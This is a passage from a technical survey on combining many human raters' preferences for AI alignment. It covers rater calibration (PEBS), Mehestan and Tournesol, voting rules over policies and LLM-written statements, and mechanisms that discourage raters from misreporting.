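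In some tasks, personal offsets matter much less. *Subjective Assessments of Legibility in Ancient Manuscript Images* (2021) attributed about 4% of the variance in legibility scores to differences between participants' baselines and about 69% to differences between the images.

### Fitting a line to each rater

PEBS models rater j's score for an answer as

score = αⱼ × r + βⱼ + error,

where r is the shared reward model's score, αⱼ is the rater's slope and βⱼ is the offset. The simplest way to find the line is to fit it to that rater's scores by least squares. With only a few scores, however, the fit may mostly reflect chance.

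PEBS therefore pulls each estimate towards the average for all raters, a standard statistical technique known as *shrinkage*:

estimate used = ω × own estimate + (1 − ω) × average, where ω = τ² / (τ² + V).

Here τ² is the variance of the true values between raters, and V is the variance that chance adds to this rater's estimate. V falls as the rater supplies more scores, so ω rises towards 1. If a rater's own scores suggest an offset 20 points above average, then with the variances Raj estimated on PRISM, PEBS would use an offset 10 points above average after five ratings and 18 points above after fifty.

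Raj fitted the lines on part of each person's ratings and used them to predict the rest. The error in the table is the root mean square error, which measures how far a typical prediction was from the actual rating, in points on the 100-point scale.

| Method | Error | Change from one shared line |
|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 27.13 | 6.3% higher |
| One line for everybody | 25.52 | – |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 | 7.02% lower |
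| Separate lines with shrinkage (PEBS) | 23.33 | 8.58% lower |

The 8.58% is therefore the reduction in error relative to a single line for everybody. Compared with separate lines, shrinkage reduces the error by less than half a point. Shrinking the offsets alone, without individual slopes, reduces the error by 7.46% relative to the single line, and Raj notes that this part of the gain appears even if the reward model's scores are shuffled. Most of the improvement comes from learning that some people give higher scores than others.

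The gain was smaller in harder tests, at 7.55% when Raj predicted each person's later ratings from earlier ones and 5.88% when he held out whole conversations. In the second test, P-GenRM, a rival method that groups similar users, achieved 8.13%.

Raj's replications gave mixed results. On PluriHarms, a set of 15,000 ratings of how harmful 150 prompts are, the error fell by 9.66%. There were enough ratings for each of the 100 raters to have scored every prompt, so differences in what they saw are unlikely to explain that gain. On another dataset the gain was only 1.21%. On MultiPref, which records preferences on a five-point scale, Raj's formula predicted a gain of 18%, but the actual gain was 0.47%. He also ran tests that treated five qualities of an answer, such as coherence, as raters. In two of these the error more than doubled, though this is weak evidence about human raters. PEBS is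 a single-author workshop paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, and all these replications are Raj's own.

Calibration also left the reward model's accuracy at picking the preferred answer unchanged, at 68.34%, because multiplying one person's scores by a positive slope and adding an offset does not change their order. Calibration matters only when a developer uses the sizes of the scores, for example by adding them up or training on the gaps between them. In one reinforcement learning test, Raj found that the uncorrected reward collapsed once the chat model had moved far enough from its original behaviour, while the corrected reward did not.

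PEBS is more accurate than the shared line only when a person has given at least five ratings, and it is less accurate with about three. Raj reports that shrinkage helped 71.9% of raters and hurt 28.1%. Shrinkage changes the estimates most for people who have given few ratings. If members of a minority tend to give fewer ratings, their PEBS estimates will make them look more typical than they are. Raj recommends checking for this where unusual raters matter to the decision.

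### Aligning raters through shared items

PEBS uses a reward model to relate one rater's scores to another's. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, instead use items that both raters have scored. They study votes on so many items that each voter scores only a small fraction of them.

Normalising each voter separately can fail badly here, even if all voters are honest and agree. Suppose film 1 is worth 1, film 2 is worth 2, and so on up to film 100. One voter scores films 1, 2 and 10, and another scores films 1, 2 and 100. Range normalisation gives each voter's best film a score of 1, so films 10 and 100 look equally good. Allouah and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, any method that normalises each voter's scores independently and then combines them film by film can fail in this way.

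Shared items solve this problem. In an example from the paper, two voters agree on the true scores of four items but use different scales, and neither scores all four.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True score | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Voter 1 | −3 | −2 | 0 | – |
| Voter 2 | – | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Voter 2, halved | – | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Voter 2, halved and lowered by 2 | – | −2 | 0 | 1 |

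Both voters scored items 2 and 3. Voter 1's scores for these items differ by 2 and voter 2's differ by 4, so we halve voter 2's scores. The halved scores are 2 points higher than voter 1's on both items, so we subtract 2 from them. The combined scores for items 1 to 4 are −3, −2, 0 and 1, which are the true scores minus 1. We can now compare items 1 and 4, although neither voter scored both.

Allouah and colleagues' algorithm, Mehestan, does this for all voters at once:

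1. It rescales each voter's scores to run from 0 to 1.
2. For each voter n, it looks for other voters who scored at least two of the same items and gave them different scores, as n did. For each such voter m, it divides m's gap between two shared items by n's gap and averages this ratio over all suitable pairs. It then averages the results over all these voters and n itself, whose own ratio is 1, to get n's multiplier.
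3. It finds a shift for each voter in a similar way, from the differences that remain on shared items.
4. It combines the aligned scores for each item.

The first step makes the result unaffected by any positive affine change to one voter's scores. In the later steps, each voter's scores help set other voters' scales, so a dishonest voter could try to shrink an opponent's multiplier and make the opponent seem almost indifferent. Mehestan therefore uses a clipped average in steps 2 and 3, which moves values outside a permitted range to the nearest edge of that range. The range widens as more voters take part, and with enough voters the result equals the ordinary average.

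### Capping one rater's effect

A voting method is *L-Lipschitz resilient* if removing any one voter changes no item's final score by more than L. So F dishonest voters can move a score by at most F × L from what it would be without them, whatever numbers they send. A voter who switches from one extreme score to the other can move the result by up to 2L, since this is the same as removing one vote and adding another.

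The plain mean offers no such protection, because one voter can move it to any value. The median also fails, although statisticians often recommend it for data with extreme values. If half the voters give an item 0 and the other half give it 8, one more voter can decide which of these is the median. Mehestan instead uses a *quadratically regularised median*, the number z that minimises

z² / (2L) + Σₙ |z − θₙ|,

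where θₙ is voter n's aligned score. The first term pulls z towards 0, the default for an item nobody has scored. Each score pulls z towards itself with the same force, however far away it is. Setting the derivative to zero gives

z = L × (number of scores above z − number of scores below z),

unless z falls exactly on somebody's score. One extra voter changes the bracket by 1, and so changes z by at most L.

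Suppose some voters have scored a film honestly, and another voter then gives it 1,000. The table shows the film's score before and after the extra vote, with L set to 0.1. For simplicity, it leaves out the rescaling steps and uses the midpoint when the median could be any of several values.

| Honest scores | Mean | Median | Capped median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None → 1,000 | None → 1,000 | 0 → 0.1 |
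| 1, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6 | 1.3 → 201 | 1.3 → 1.4 | 0.4 → 0.5 |
| Ten scores of 0 and ten of 8 | 4 → 51.4 | 4 → 8 | 0 → 0.1 |
| Ten each of 1, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6 | 1.3 → 25.7 | 1.3 → 1.4 | 1.2 → 1.2 |

The second row also shows the drawback of the cap. Four honest people agree that the film deserves between 1 and 1.6, but the capped median is only 0.4. With forty people, it rises to 1.2. A smaller L limits the damage each voter can do, but an item then needs more votes before its score reflects what people think of it.

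Allouah and colleagues' guarantee for Mehestan as a whole has the same cost. If honest voters agree and every two of them have suitable items in common, the algorithm recovers their shared preferences exactly once the number of voters scoring each item exceeds

(8 / L) × (largest gap / smallest gap)²,

where the gaps are differences between the items' true scores. In the four-item example, the largest gap is 4 and the smallest is 1, so with L = 0.1 the formula asks for more than 1,280 voters per item. This number is sufficient but may not be necessary. The researchers leave open whether a better algorithm could manage with fewer.

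### Tests with simulated voters

Allouah and colleagues tested Mehestan with 150 simulated voters and 300 items. All honest voters had the same underlying preferences, but each scored only some of the items, on a scale with a random multiplier and shift. To make the task harder, half of the honest voters never scored the best fifth of the items, and the other half never scored the worst fifth. The researchers ran each test 20 times and measured the correlation between the results and the true scores.

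The plain median failed to recover the true scores. Taking the median after range normalisation worked better, but it didn't recover them fully even when voters scored more items. Mehestan recovered them fully when there was enough overlap between the items voters scored, but did worse than normalisation followed by the median when voters scored very few items. If each voter scores 10% of 300 items at random, two voters share three items on average. At 2%, there is almost no overlap for Mehestan to use, with only about one shared item for every eight pairs of voters.

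Another test included dishonest voters who scored every item and all gave identical random scores, while each honest voter scored about 8% of the items. Mehestan with L = 0.1 withstood these dishonest voters much better than Mehestan without a cap, which performed poorly. When every voter was honest, the cap reduced accuracy only slightly.

These tests show that Mehestan can remove differences in scale when honest voters agree, but not how it behaves when their preferences differ.

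### Tournesol

On the website Tournesol, users compare two YouTube videos at a time by moving a slider towards the one they would recommend more widely, so each judgment also records how strong the preference is. *Tournesol* (2021) describes the site's first algorithm, which learned each user's scores and the overall scores together by minimising a single loss function.

Since September 2023 the site has used a pipeline that includes a modified version of Mehestan. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022) describes this pipeline, which first turns each user's comparisons into scores with a generalised Bradley–Terry model. The pipeline skips Mehestan's first step because the slider's fixed ends already give the scores a reasonably similar scale.

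Most users have made too few comparisons for Mehestan to align them all with one another, and the full calculation was too slow for the site's small server. The pipeline therefore selects the 100 most active users who meet a minimum level of trust and aligns everyone else to them.

It then combines the scores with a capped version of the 20% quantile (the score that a fifth of votes fall below) instead of the median. This favours videos that nearly everybody finds good. Without the cap, a video that 70% of users love and 30% hate would get its score from the users who hate it. With L = 0.1, one user with a full vote can change a video's score at this step by at most 10 points on the site's displayed scale of −100 to 100.

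A cap on each account doesn't help much if one person can open a thousand accounts. Tournesol gives full trust to users with email addresses from domains where fake accounts are hard to create, and these users can vouch for others. Untrusted users also get a vote, but the pipeline limits their combined weight. If a thousand untrusted accounts rate a video that nobody else has rated, their combined weight is two full votes, and they can raise its displayed score from 0 to at most about 20.

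Because the cap pulls scores towards 0, the designers also had to decide what a score of 0 means. Unrated videos score 0. Users mostly rate good videos, so the average rated video is probably better than a random one. Hoang and colleagues therefore shift the scores, assuming that 15% of rated videos are worse than a random YouTube video.

By September 2024, more than 10,000 active users had made over 190,000 comparisons of more than 35,000 videos, or about 19 per user. The real data were messier than the simulations. After alignment, many scores were more than 30 standard deviations from the mean, so the designers rescaled the scores to fit about 90% of them within the normal range and let the rest fall outside it.

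There is little evidence from the live platform that the results are better. Hoang and colleagues collected no systematic feedback, though they say several active users noticed a significant improvement in how the site interpreted their judgments. In their simulations, untrustworthy users reversed the honest users' typical preferences. A small L protected better against them, while a larger L was more accurate when most users were honest.

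### Where the corrections fail

Two raters with no items in common can't be aligned directly. One shared item is enough to find the shift between them but not the multiplier. If a voter shares too few items with everybody else, Mehestan leaves that voter's multiplier at 1, so the voter keeps the scale from range normalisation. PEBS doesn't need shared items, but any error in the reward model affects its estimates of people's scales.

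A shift and a slope also can't undo a curved distortion. Suppose films are worth 0, 25 and 100, and a rater reports ten times the square root of each value, or 0, 50 and 100. The worst and best films already have the right scores, so any straight-line correction that fixes the middle score must make at least one of the others wrong. So neither method meets Shelton's standard, which requires invariance to every monotonic change. PEBS doesn't fully remove even a simple shift when there are few ratings. After five ratings, shrinkage leaves about half of the shift uncorrected.

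Genuine disagreement causes a different problem, because both methods treat raters as if they measured the same thing. Residents A and B have both scored all three programmes, so they have plenty of overlap. On the 0–1 scale, A's scores for X, Y and Z are 1, 0 and 0.6, and B's are 0, 1 and 0.9. Without the cap, Mehestan would multiply A's scores by 1.07 and B's by 1.74. B would then count for about 60% more than A, mainly because B sees little difference between Y and Z while A sees a large one. The algorithm treats this difference in taste as evidence that B's scale is too narrow.

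PEBS has a similar problem. If the shared reward model matched A's preferences, B's line would slope downwards. A designer who divided B's scores by that negative slope to put them on the common scale would turn B's dislikes into likes.

We could predict every rater's scores perfectly and still not know how much each rater should count. Suppose A's slope is twice B's, and A scores the first of two answers 20 points higher than the second, while B scores it 15 points lower. If we add the scores, the first answer wins. If we divide by slopes of 2 and 1 before adding, A's gap shrinks to 10 points and the second answer wins. Dividing makes sense if A only stretches the scale, but not if A cares twice as much. PEBS predicts A's scores equally well in both cases, so we can't use its lower error to decide which answer to choose.

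## Aggregating policies instead of rewards (2024–2026)

Even after raters are calibrated, the agent still adds up their scores, so somebody has to decide how much one rater's point is worth relative to another's. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) instead uses each rater's rewards only to rank the policies the agent could follow, then combines the rankings with voting rules. Doubling a rater's rewards, or adding 5 to each, doesn't change that rater's ranking.

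There are far too many policies to rank one by one. An agent with 243 situations and six actions has 6²⁴³ policies that never choose at random, roughly a 1 followed by 189 zeros, and infinitely many that sometimes do. The three researchers therefore measure the size of the set of policies a rater likes less than a given one, instead of counting them.

### Policies as points in a space

They describe a policy by its *state-action frequencies*. The frequency d(s, a) is the long-run share of time in which the agent is in situation s and takes action a. The frequencies add up to 1, and the agent must enter each situation as often as it leaves it. All the frequencies that meet these conditions form a solid with flat faces, and each point in it gives a policy:

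π(s, a) = d(s, a) / Σₐ′ d(s, a′)

A policy's return for a rater is the sum of d(s, a) × R(s, a) over all situations and actions, where R is the rater's reward. Policies with the same return therefore lie on a flat slice through the solid. The rater's *rank* for a policy is the share of the solid's volume on the lower-return side of the policy's slice, which is also the chance that the rater prefers the policy to one drawn at random from the solid.

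Averaging frequencies works better than averaging action probabilities in Shelton's one-way door problem. Averaging the frequencies of the two sources' ideal policies gives a policy that picks a side at random in the middle state and then nearly always keeps going that way, because only the policy that goes left spends much time on the left. Each source gets about half of its best possible return.

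### The household's triangle

The household has only one situation, so the frequencies are the probabilities of showing X, Y and Z. The policies form a triangle with one programme at each corner. On the 0–1 scale, A scores X, Y and Z at 1, 0 and 0.6, so A's return is the probability of X plus 0.6 times the probability of Z.

When v is at most 0.6, the policies that give A a return below v fill a triangle in the Y corner. The triangle extends a fraction v of the way towards X and v/0.6 of the way towards Z, so it covers v²/0.6 of the total area. For higher v, measuring from the X corner gives a rank of 1 − (1 − v)²/0.4. B's ranks use the same formulas, with 0.9 in place of 0.6 and 0.1 in place of 0.4.

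Showing X or Y with equal probability is worth 0.5 to both residents, so it ranks at 42% for A and 28% for B. Always showing Z ranks at 60% for A and 90% for B. These ranks stay the same if A goes back to scores of 100, 0 and 60.

Alamdari and colleagues adapt several voting rules to these ranks:

- The *Borda count* selects the policy with the highest total rank.
- Under *α-approval*, a rater approves every policy with a rank of at least α, and the policy with the most approvals wins.
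- A policy is *q-quantile fair* if every rater gives it a rank of at least q. The *max-quantile rule* makes q as large as possible.
- The *proportional veto core*, which Hervé Moulin proposed in 1981, lets x% of the raters veto x% of the policies. A group blocks a policy if all its members prefer a set of other policies that is too large for everybody else to veto.

In the household, either resident alone can block a policy they rank below 50%, and the two together can block a policy if they both prefer another. To find a policy in the core, the n raters take turns removing the remaining policies they like least, each removing up to almost 1/n of the original volume.

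| Rule | Policy if B scores Z at 0.9 | Ranks for A and B | Policy if B scores Z at 0.3 | Ranks for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances | A third each | 47%, 45% | A third each | 47%, 54% |
| Borda count | Z | 60%, 90% | 64% X, 36% Y | 67%, 42% |
| Max-quantile | 88% Z, 12% X | 69%, 69% | 57% X, 43% Y | 54%, 54% |
| Veto, A first | 91% Z, 9% Y | 50%, 92% | 55% X, 45% Y | 50%, 57% |
| Veto, B first | 75% Z, 25% X | 78%, 50% | 59% X, 41% Y | 58%, 50% |

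B ranks the three programmes in the same order in both cases, but the result of every voting rule changes between them. This is because the rules also use B's ranking of mixtures, which reflects the relative sizes of B's gaps between programmes.

The table also shows that vetoing last is an advantage. The second resident vetoes nearly everything the first left, keeping only their own favourites. A procedure called veto by consumption avoids this by letting everyone veto at the same time.

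### Why 37% is always possible

Some policy always has a rank of at least 1/e, or about 37%, for every rater. Alamdari and colleagues prove this with the solid's *centroid*, its centre of gravity. In a triangle, a line through the centroid parallel to one side cuts off a smaller triangle two-thirds as wide and two-thirds as high, with 4/9 of the area. An inequality that Branko Grünbaum proved in 1960 shows that no straight cut through the centroid leaves less than this on either side. In d dimensions the smallest possible share is

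(d / (d + 1))ᵈ,

which falls towards 1/e as d grows. Since each rater's slice through the centroid is flat, every rater must like at least this share of the policies no better than the centroid policy.

In the household, the centroid policy gives each programme an equal chance, and its ranks of 47% and 45% are just above the guaranteed 44.4%. We can reach the limit exactly with three residents who each dislike a different programme and like the other two equally. Equal chances then give everyone a rank of 4/9, and any other policy gives somebody less. (The example in the paper has each rater like one different action instead, but in that case equal chances give everybody 5/9.)

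The 37% guarantee holds for any number of raters, whereas a single rater's veto power shrinks as the group grows. In a group of ten, the veto core guarantees a single rater a rank of only about 10%. But 37% is still low, because a policy drawn at random has an average rank of 50% for each rater. The centroid also doesn't depend on the raters' preferences.

The max-quantile rule searches for the highest q at which some policy has a rank of at least q for every rater. For each trial value of q, it computes the return that each rater needs for a rank of q, then uses linear programming to check whether any policy gives all raters at least the return they need. It raises q if such a policy exists and lowers it otherwise.

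### Which rules are hard to compute

At α = 1, a rater approves only policies that are optimal for them, and the rule becomes plurality voting. Finding the winner is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. The difficulty arises when, for each pair of raters who disagree, there is a situation in which the two want different actions. A policy can then be optimal for a whole group only if no two of its members disagree, and finding the largest such group is a well-known hard problem. Unless a central conjecture of computer science is false, no fast algorithm can guarantee much more than 1/√n of the maximum number of approvals.

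Alamdari and colleagues also prove that α-approval is NP-hard for any α above 7/8. For α below 1/e, the problem is easy because a policy that everybody approves always exists. They leave open the complexity for α between these values and for the Borda count, which they suspect is also hard.

In practice they use *mixed-integer linear programming*, which combines ordinary quantities with yes-or-no choices. Each rater i has a variable aᵢ that is 1 if the rater approves the policy and 0 otherwise. The solver maximises the number of approvals while requiring that

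aᵢ × (return needed for a rank of α) ≤ rater i's return.

If returns start at 0, this condition has no effect on a rater whose aᵢ is 0. Such problems can take very long to solve in the worst case, but the solver needs only one yes-or-no variable per rater.

The max-quantile policy also approximately maximizes the Borda count. If all n raters give a policy a rank of at least q, its total is at least qn. No policy can score more than n, so it gets at least a fraction q of the highest possible total. In the household example, the max-quantile policy scores 1.38 and the Borda winner scores 1.5.

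### Guarding five warehouses

Alamdari and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated agent that guards five warehouses. Each warehouse is in a normal, risky or incident stage, so there are 3⁵ = 243 possible situations. At each step the agent can check one warehouse, which returns it to normal, or do nothing. Any warehouse it doesn't check may get worse.

Each simulated rater values certain warehouses and loses points whenever one of those warehouses has an incident that the agent isn't attending to. The penalty is between 100 and 250 points, multiplied by the rater's scale, which ranges from 0.25 to the number of raters. With five raters, one rater's scale could be 20 times as large as another's.

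In the first test, five raters each valued a different warehouse. In the second, ten raters valued random sets of warehouses. The table gives averages over ten simulated environments. The *Gini index* and *Nash welfare* are both calculated from returns normalised to run from 0 to 1. The Gini index is 0 if all raters do equally well. Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the returns, so it is low if any rater does very badly.

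| Rule | Gini, five raters | Nash welfare, five raters | Gini, ten raters | Nash welfare, ten raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sum of returns | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
| Best for the worst-off rater | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| 80% approval | 0.123 | 0.519 | 0.135 | 0.674 |
| 90% approval | 0.079 | 0.529 | 0.126 | 0.675 |
| Borda count | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| Max-quantile | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |

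With five raters, the sum left one rater with almost nothing. The gap is smaller with ten raters, probably because their lists overlap, so checking a warehouse for one rater also helps others. The max-quantile rule still has a clearly lower Gini index than the sum. Its lead in Nash welfare is only 0.07, with standard errors of 0.02 and 0.05, so ten environments aren't enough to settle that comparison.

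The experiment leaves out an important comparison, the sum of normalised returns. The sum and the worst-off rule both used raw returns, while the two measures use normalised ones. Summing normalised returns would also have removed the differences in scale, without needing ranks. The results therefore show how badly methods that use raw returns can perform, but not that ranks do better than the older method of normalising returns before adding them.

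### Where the scale can return

Ranks meet Shelton's standard in principle, since a change that keeps the order of a rater's returns doesn't move any policy to the other side of a slice. Changes to individual rewards can do so, as B's two scores for Z showed. Alamdari and colleagues claim only that affine changes to rewards are harmless. Their linear programs also need returns that are linear in the frequencies, so the agent couldn't work directly with squared returns.

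A second problem is that the tie-break depends on the scale of each rater's rewards. Many policies may get the same number of approvals, and the researchers then choose the one with the highest sum of returns. This ensures that no other policy is better for one rater and at least as good for the rest, but changing one rater's scale can change which policy is chosen.

Under 80% approval in the household, A approves only X and B approves only Y and Z, so the tie-break decides. X wins if the tie-break adds raw returns (100 against 60.9 for Z), but Z wins if it adds returns normalised to run from 0 to 1 (1.5 against 1). Alamdari and colleagues normalise returns in their theory, which protects the tie-break from affine changes but not from every monotonic change. For example, raising B's normalised returns to the tenth power keeps all the ranks the same but lowers Z's total to 0.95, so Z loses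 to X and Y, which total 1 each.

How much the tie-break matters depends on the rule. The max-quantile rule leaves the household only one policy to choose, so there is no tie to break. With approval voting, a low threshold makes the choice depend almost entirely on the tie-break, and the outcome approaches that of adding up returns. Choosing the tied policy with the highest total rank would again make the result independent of the reward scales, but it requires solving the harder Borda problem.

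### What happens when an action has a copy

Volumes depend on how the designer describes the choices. Suppose the television system lists X twice, perhaps because two channels show it. The triangle of policies becomes a pyramid with four corners, two of which are X. Policies that show X often now make up a larger share of the volume, so Z looks worse to A and better to B.

| | X listed once | X listed twice |
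|---|---|---|
| A's rank for Z | 60% | 36% |
| B's rank for Z | 90% | 99% |
| Borda winner | Z | 87% Z, 13% X |
| Max-quantile winner | 88% Z, 12% X | 64% Z, 36% X |

The max-quantile rule now shows A's favourite about three times as often, although nobody's preferences have changed. A designer can merge exact copies, but near-copies are harder to handle. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) requires that adding an exact copy of an answer leave a reward model's learned rewards unchanged. Some voting rules for choosing a lottery meet a similar standard. Halpern and colleagues point out that exact copies don't affect *maximal lotteries*, which Nash learning from human feedback computes in the simplest case. But near-copies can change the lottery, however close they are to the original.

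*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) argues that ignoring copies can be a mistake. In its example, a language model writes 99 neutral summaries of a debate and one that insults a minority. If voters see the neutral summaries as interchangeable, a rule that ignores copies treats this as a choice between two options, and a slight majority can choose the insulting one. Under the proportional veto core, the minority can block that summary because it prefers so many of the alternatives.

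Measuring options by volume treats them all equally, which isn't always sensible. Suppose the options are the numbers from 0 to 1, and 99 voters like only 0 while one likes only 1. The two numbers that matter have no volume, so the voters could veto both. A probability distribution over statements therefore replaces volume in determining how much each group can veto.

But somebody then has to choose the distribution, and Chooi and colleagues accept that it must be broadly acceptable to the voters. One of their suggestions is to rescale each voter's utilities to add up to 1, then weight each option by its average utility. This normalisation again assumes that everyone's preferences deserve the same total weight.

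### From volumes to samples of text

Even in the warehouse world, Alamdari and colleagues estimated volumes instead of computing them exactly. They drew 500,000 random policies and fitted a smooth curve to each rater's returns. This took up to two hours per environment on 20 parallel processes, while each voting rule took less than ten minutes. This sample is too small to distinguish a policy that beats all but one in a million from one that beats all but one in a billion, so the ranks of very good policies depend on the fitted curve. The researchers think the method needs better algorithms to handle more than thousands of raters, situations and actions.

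A language model has far more situations than that, because every unfinished text is a new one. The volume of its policy space also wouldn't be very informative, since most policies in it write gibberish. It is much easier to rank single answers against others that the model is likely to write. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) scores an answer by the share of a reference model's answers that have an equal or lower reward. *InfAlign* (2024) proves that this kind of rank stays the same under any strictly increasing transform of the reward.

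Both methods start from a single reward model. A developer could instead fit a separate reward model to each rater and add up the ranks each answer receives, which would give a Borda count over the language model's own answers. With 100 sampled answers, each estimated rank would have a standard error of at most five percentage points, however many answers are possible. But an answer's rank, unlike a policy's, would be the same whether B scored Z at 0.9 or 0.3.

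Chooi and colleagues similarly apply the veto core to text. Their algorithm samples a set of statements from a language model, then repeatedly picks a voter at random and removes that voter's least favourite statement until one is left. They allow a small slack, ε, so a group must prefer an extra share ε of the statements before it can block one. The number of samples grows roughly as 1/ε² and doesn't depend on the number of voters or possible statements. They prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

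The guarantee still requires many statements. For a slack of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 10,800. Thirty would be enough to include a suitable statement with that confidence, but not to identify it.

Much smaller samples worked well in their experiments. For each of six political topics, they had a language model play 100 people, write a statement for each and rank all the statements from each person's point of view. They applied the voting rules to only 20 of the people and 20 of the statements, then measured the smallest slack at which no group among all 100 people could block the winner. The table shows the averages for abortion, the topic with the largest differences between the voting rules.

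| Rule | Slack needed |
|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.0008 |
| Borda count | 0.0075 |
| Schulze, a majority-based rule | 0.0108 |
| Plurality | 0.0865 |
| A random statement | 0.0609 |

The researchers scored every rule by the condition that veto by consumption is designed to meet, so veto by consumption was bound to do well. The Borda count came second on all six topics. The voters were simulated, but the rules finished in the same order on data from real elections. *Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026) describes a family of veto rules that weight each option by the number of voters who rank it among their top k. If k is 1, only first choices count, and if k is the number of options, all options have equal weight, as in the original proportional veto core. The designer therefore sets the balance between majority power and protection of minorities by choosing k.

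*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) comes closer to combining whole policies for text, without using volumes. It finds the lottery over a set of statements that maximises Nash welfare, then derives a policy that writes one token at a time and produces each statement with the probability the lottery assigns it. As with Nash's bargaining product, multiplying one rater's utilities by a positive constant wouldn't change the best lottery, but adding a constant to them could.

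## Raters who exaggerate or give far more feedback than others (2020–2026)

Putting raters on a common scale corrects for honest differences in how they use numbers. Raters can still misreport their preferences on that scale, and in pooled training a rater who supplies most of the labels can largely determine the result.

### How a rater gains by overstating

Suppose five raters score an answer from 0 to 10, and their honest scores are 3, 5, 6, 8 and 8. The mean is 6. If one of the raters whose honest score is 8 reports 10 instead, the mean rises to 6.4, which is closer to what that rater wants. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) calls this kind of overreporting a natural strategy for RLHF raters who score on a fixed scale.

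The others can do the same. If all five keep adjusting their reports, the reports settle at 0, 0, 10, 10 and 10. The mean happens to be 6 again, but the rater who thinks the answer deserves 6 now has to report 10 to keep it there. The developer can no longer tell from the reports how good anybody thinks the answer is.

The median of the honest scores is also 6, and it stays at 6 when the rater reports 10. *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review* (2018) proves that nobody gains by misreporting their score when the median is used, for the same reason that residents choosing a volume can't gain by exaggerating their favourite setting.

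This proof assumes that raters want each item's final score to be close to their own. Raters of television programmes probably care more about which programme wins. Suppose three residents score programme X at 9, 4 and 6, and programme Y at 3, 5 and 7. The medians are 6 and 5, so X wins, although the third resident prefers Y. If that resident reports 0 for X instead of 6, X's median falls to 4 and Y wins.

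Medians can also contradict each other. Suppose three raters score an answer's accuracy and style at (5, 0), (0, 5) and (0, 0), and each rater's total is the sum of the two. The median is 0 for both accuracy and style but 5 for the total. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) treats this as a general problem, because requiring both consistent collective judgments and immunity to manipulation leads to another impossibility result.

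Raters who compare answers have no scores to inflate, but they can misreport which answer they prefer. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that raters have a reason to misreport once they understand that pooling works like a Borda count. It suggests voting rules that are harder to manipulate, such as those that always choose the option that beats every other by a majority, if there is one.

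### Making people live with their own choices

In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) tried to discourage lying by making liars worse off. In an *assistance game*, a robot tries to maximise a person's reward, which it has to infer from what the person does. In the multi-principal version, the robot tries to maximise the sum of several people's rewards.

One simple design pools everybody's demonstrations and fits a single reward function to them. The robot's behaviour then matches the average demonstration, so a strategic person demonstrates

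N × (own ideal) − (sum of the other people's demonstrations),

where N is the number of people. Suppose you want the robot to spend 60% of its time in the kitchen, and the only other person spends 20% of the demonstration there. You should spend all of yours there, because the average is then 60%. Shelton's algorithm applies the same kind of correction when it casts a source's votes.

Fickinger and colleagues wrote a program to find such demonstrations in a small grid world. One simulated person did best by being honest when the other had similar tastes, but not when the other cared about something entirely different. The program took very little time, so the difficulty of working out a good lie doesn't protect against dishonesty.

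Their remedy is shared control. Each person operates the robot for T turns and receives the reward from whatever it does during those turns. The robot then makes one choice of its own. It takes each person's most frequent choice as their vote and follows the majority or, failing that, the largest group. If someone's favourite is worth R and their next best option is worth Δ less, hiding the favourite on more than half of the turns costs at least TΔ/2. The lie can gain at most R from the robot's single choice, so it can't pay if

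T > 2R / Δ.

On the household's 0–1 scale, each resident's favourite programme is worth 1. Resident A's next best is worth 0.6, so A needs more than 5 evenings in control, while resident B's next best is worth 0.9, so B needs more than 20. Multiplying all of one person's rewards by the same positive constant changes neither threshold.

Securing one honest choice this way takes many evenings. If the robot were going to choose the programme for the next hundred evenings, B would need more than 2,000 evenings. The method suits situations in which people do most of the work themselves while the robot learns, which is a serious limit for an agent meant to reduce their work.

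Even a smaller personal stake in the option they vote for can reduce people's incentive to lie. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games: Definition and Collegial Mechanisms*, considered three people voting on three options, with ties broken at random and each person's rewards adding up to 1. If people only announce their votes, a third of all possible preferences give a person a reason to lie in some situations. The share falls to a ninth if each person must also experience the option they vote for, and that experience matters as much to them as the robot's choice.

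You have a reason to lie when the other two people vote for your second and third choices. Voting for your favourite then produces a three-way tie, while voting for your second choice makes it win. With each person's scores rescaled to add up to 1, the tie is worth 1/3 on average, and the second choice is worth 0.38 to A and 0.47 to B. Their first choices are worth 0.63 and 0.53. Both would therefore lie if they only had to announce a vote. If they also had to watch what they voted for, A would vote honestly, but B would still lie because B likes the second choice almost as much as the first.

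Honest votes for favourites can't identify a compromise such as Z. The researchers therefore also designed a mechanism that carries out each person's choice only the first time they make it, which leads people to reveal their whole ranking. It then gives more points to higher-ranked options and draws an option at random, with some chance of ignoring the points. The mechanism has a worst-case guarantee, but in the household it would show Z about 30% of the time, slightly less often than if each of the three programmes had an equal chance.

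### Charging for influence

In auctions, economists encourage honesty by making people pay for the losses they impose on others. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to a company that fine-tunes one language model for several groups, such as the departments of a firm. Each group reports a reward model and its number of members. The company trains the model to maximise the groups' total reward, weighted by size, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model.

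Sun and colleagues proved that, without payments, a group that values every answer, but some more than others, can always gain by understating the value of its least favourite. Normalising the reward models doesn't prevent this. A group can also exaggerate its size, which is the same manipulation as submitting extra labels.

Under their payment rule, group i pays

(the others' best possible welfare without i) − (the others' welfare with i),

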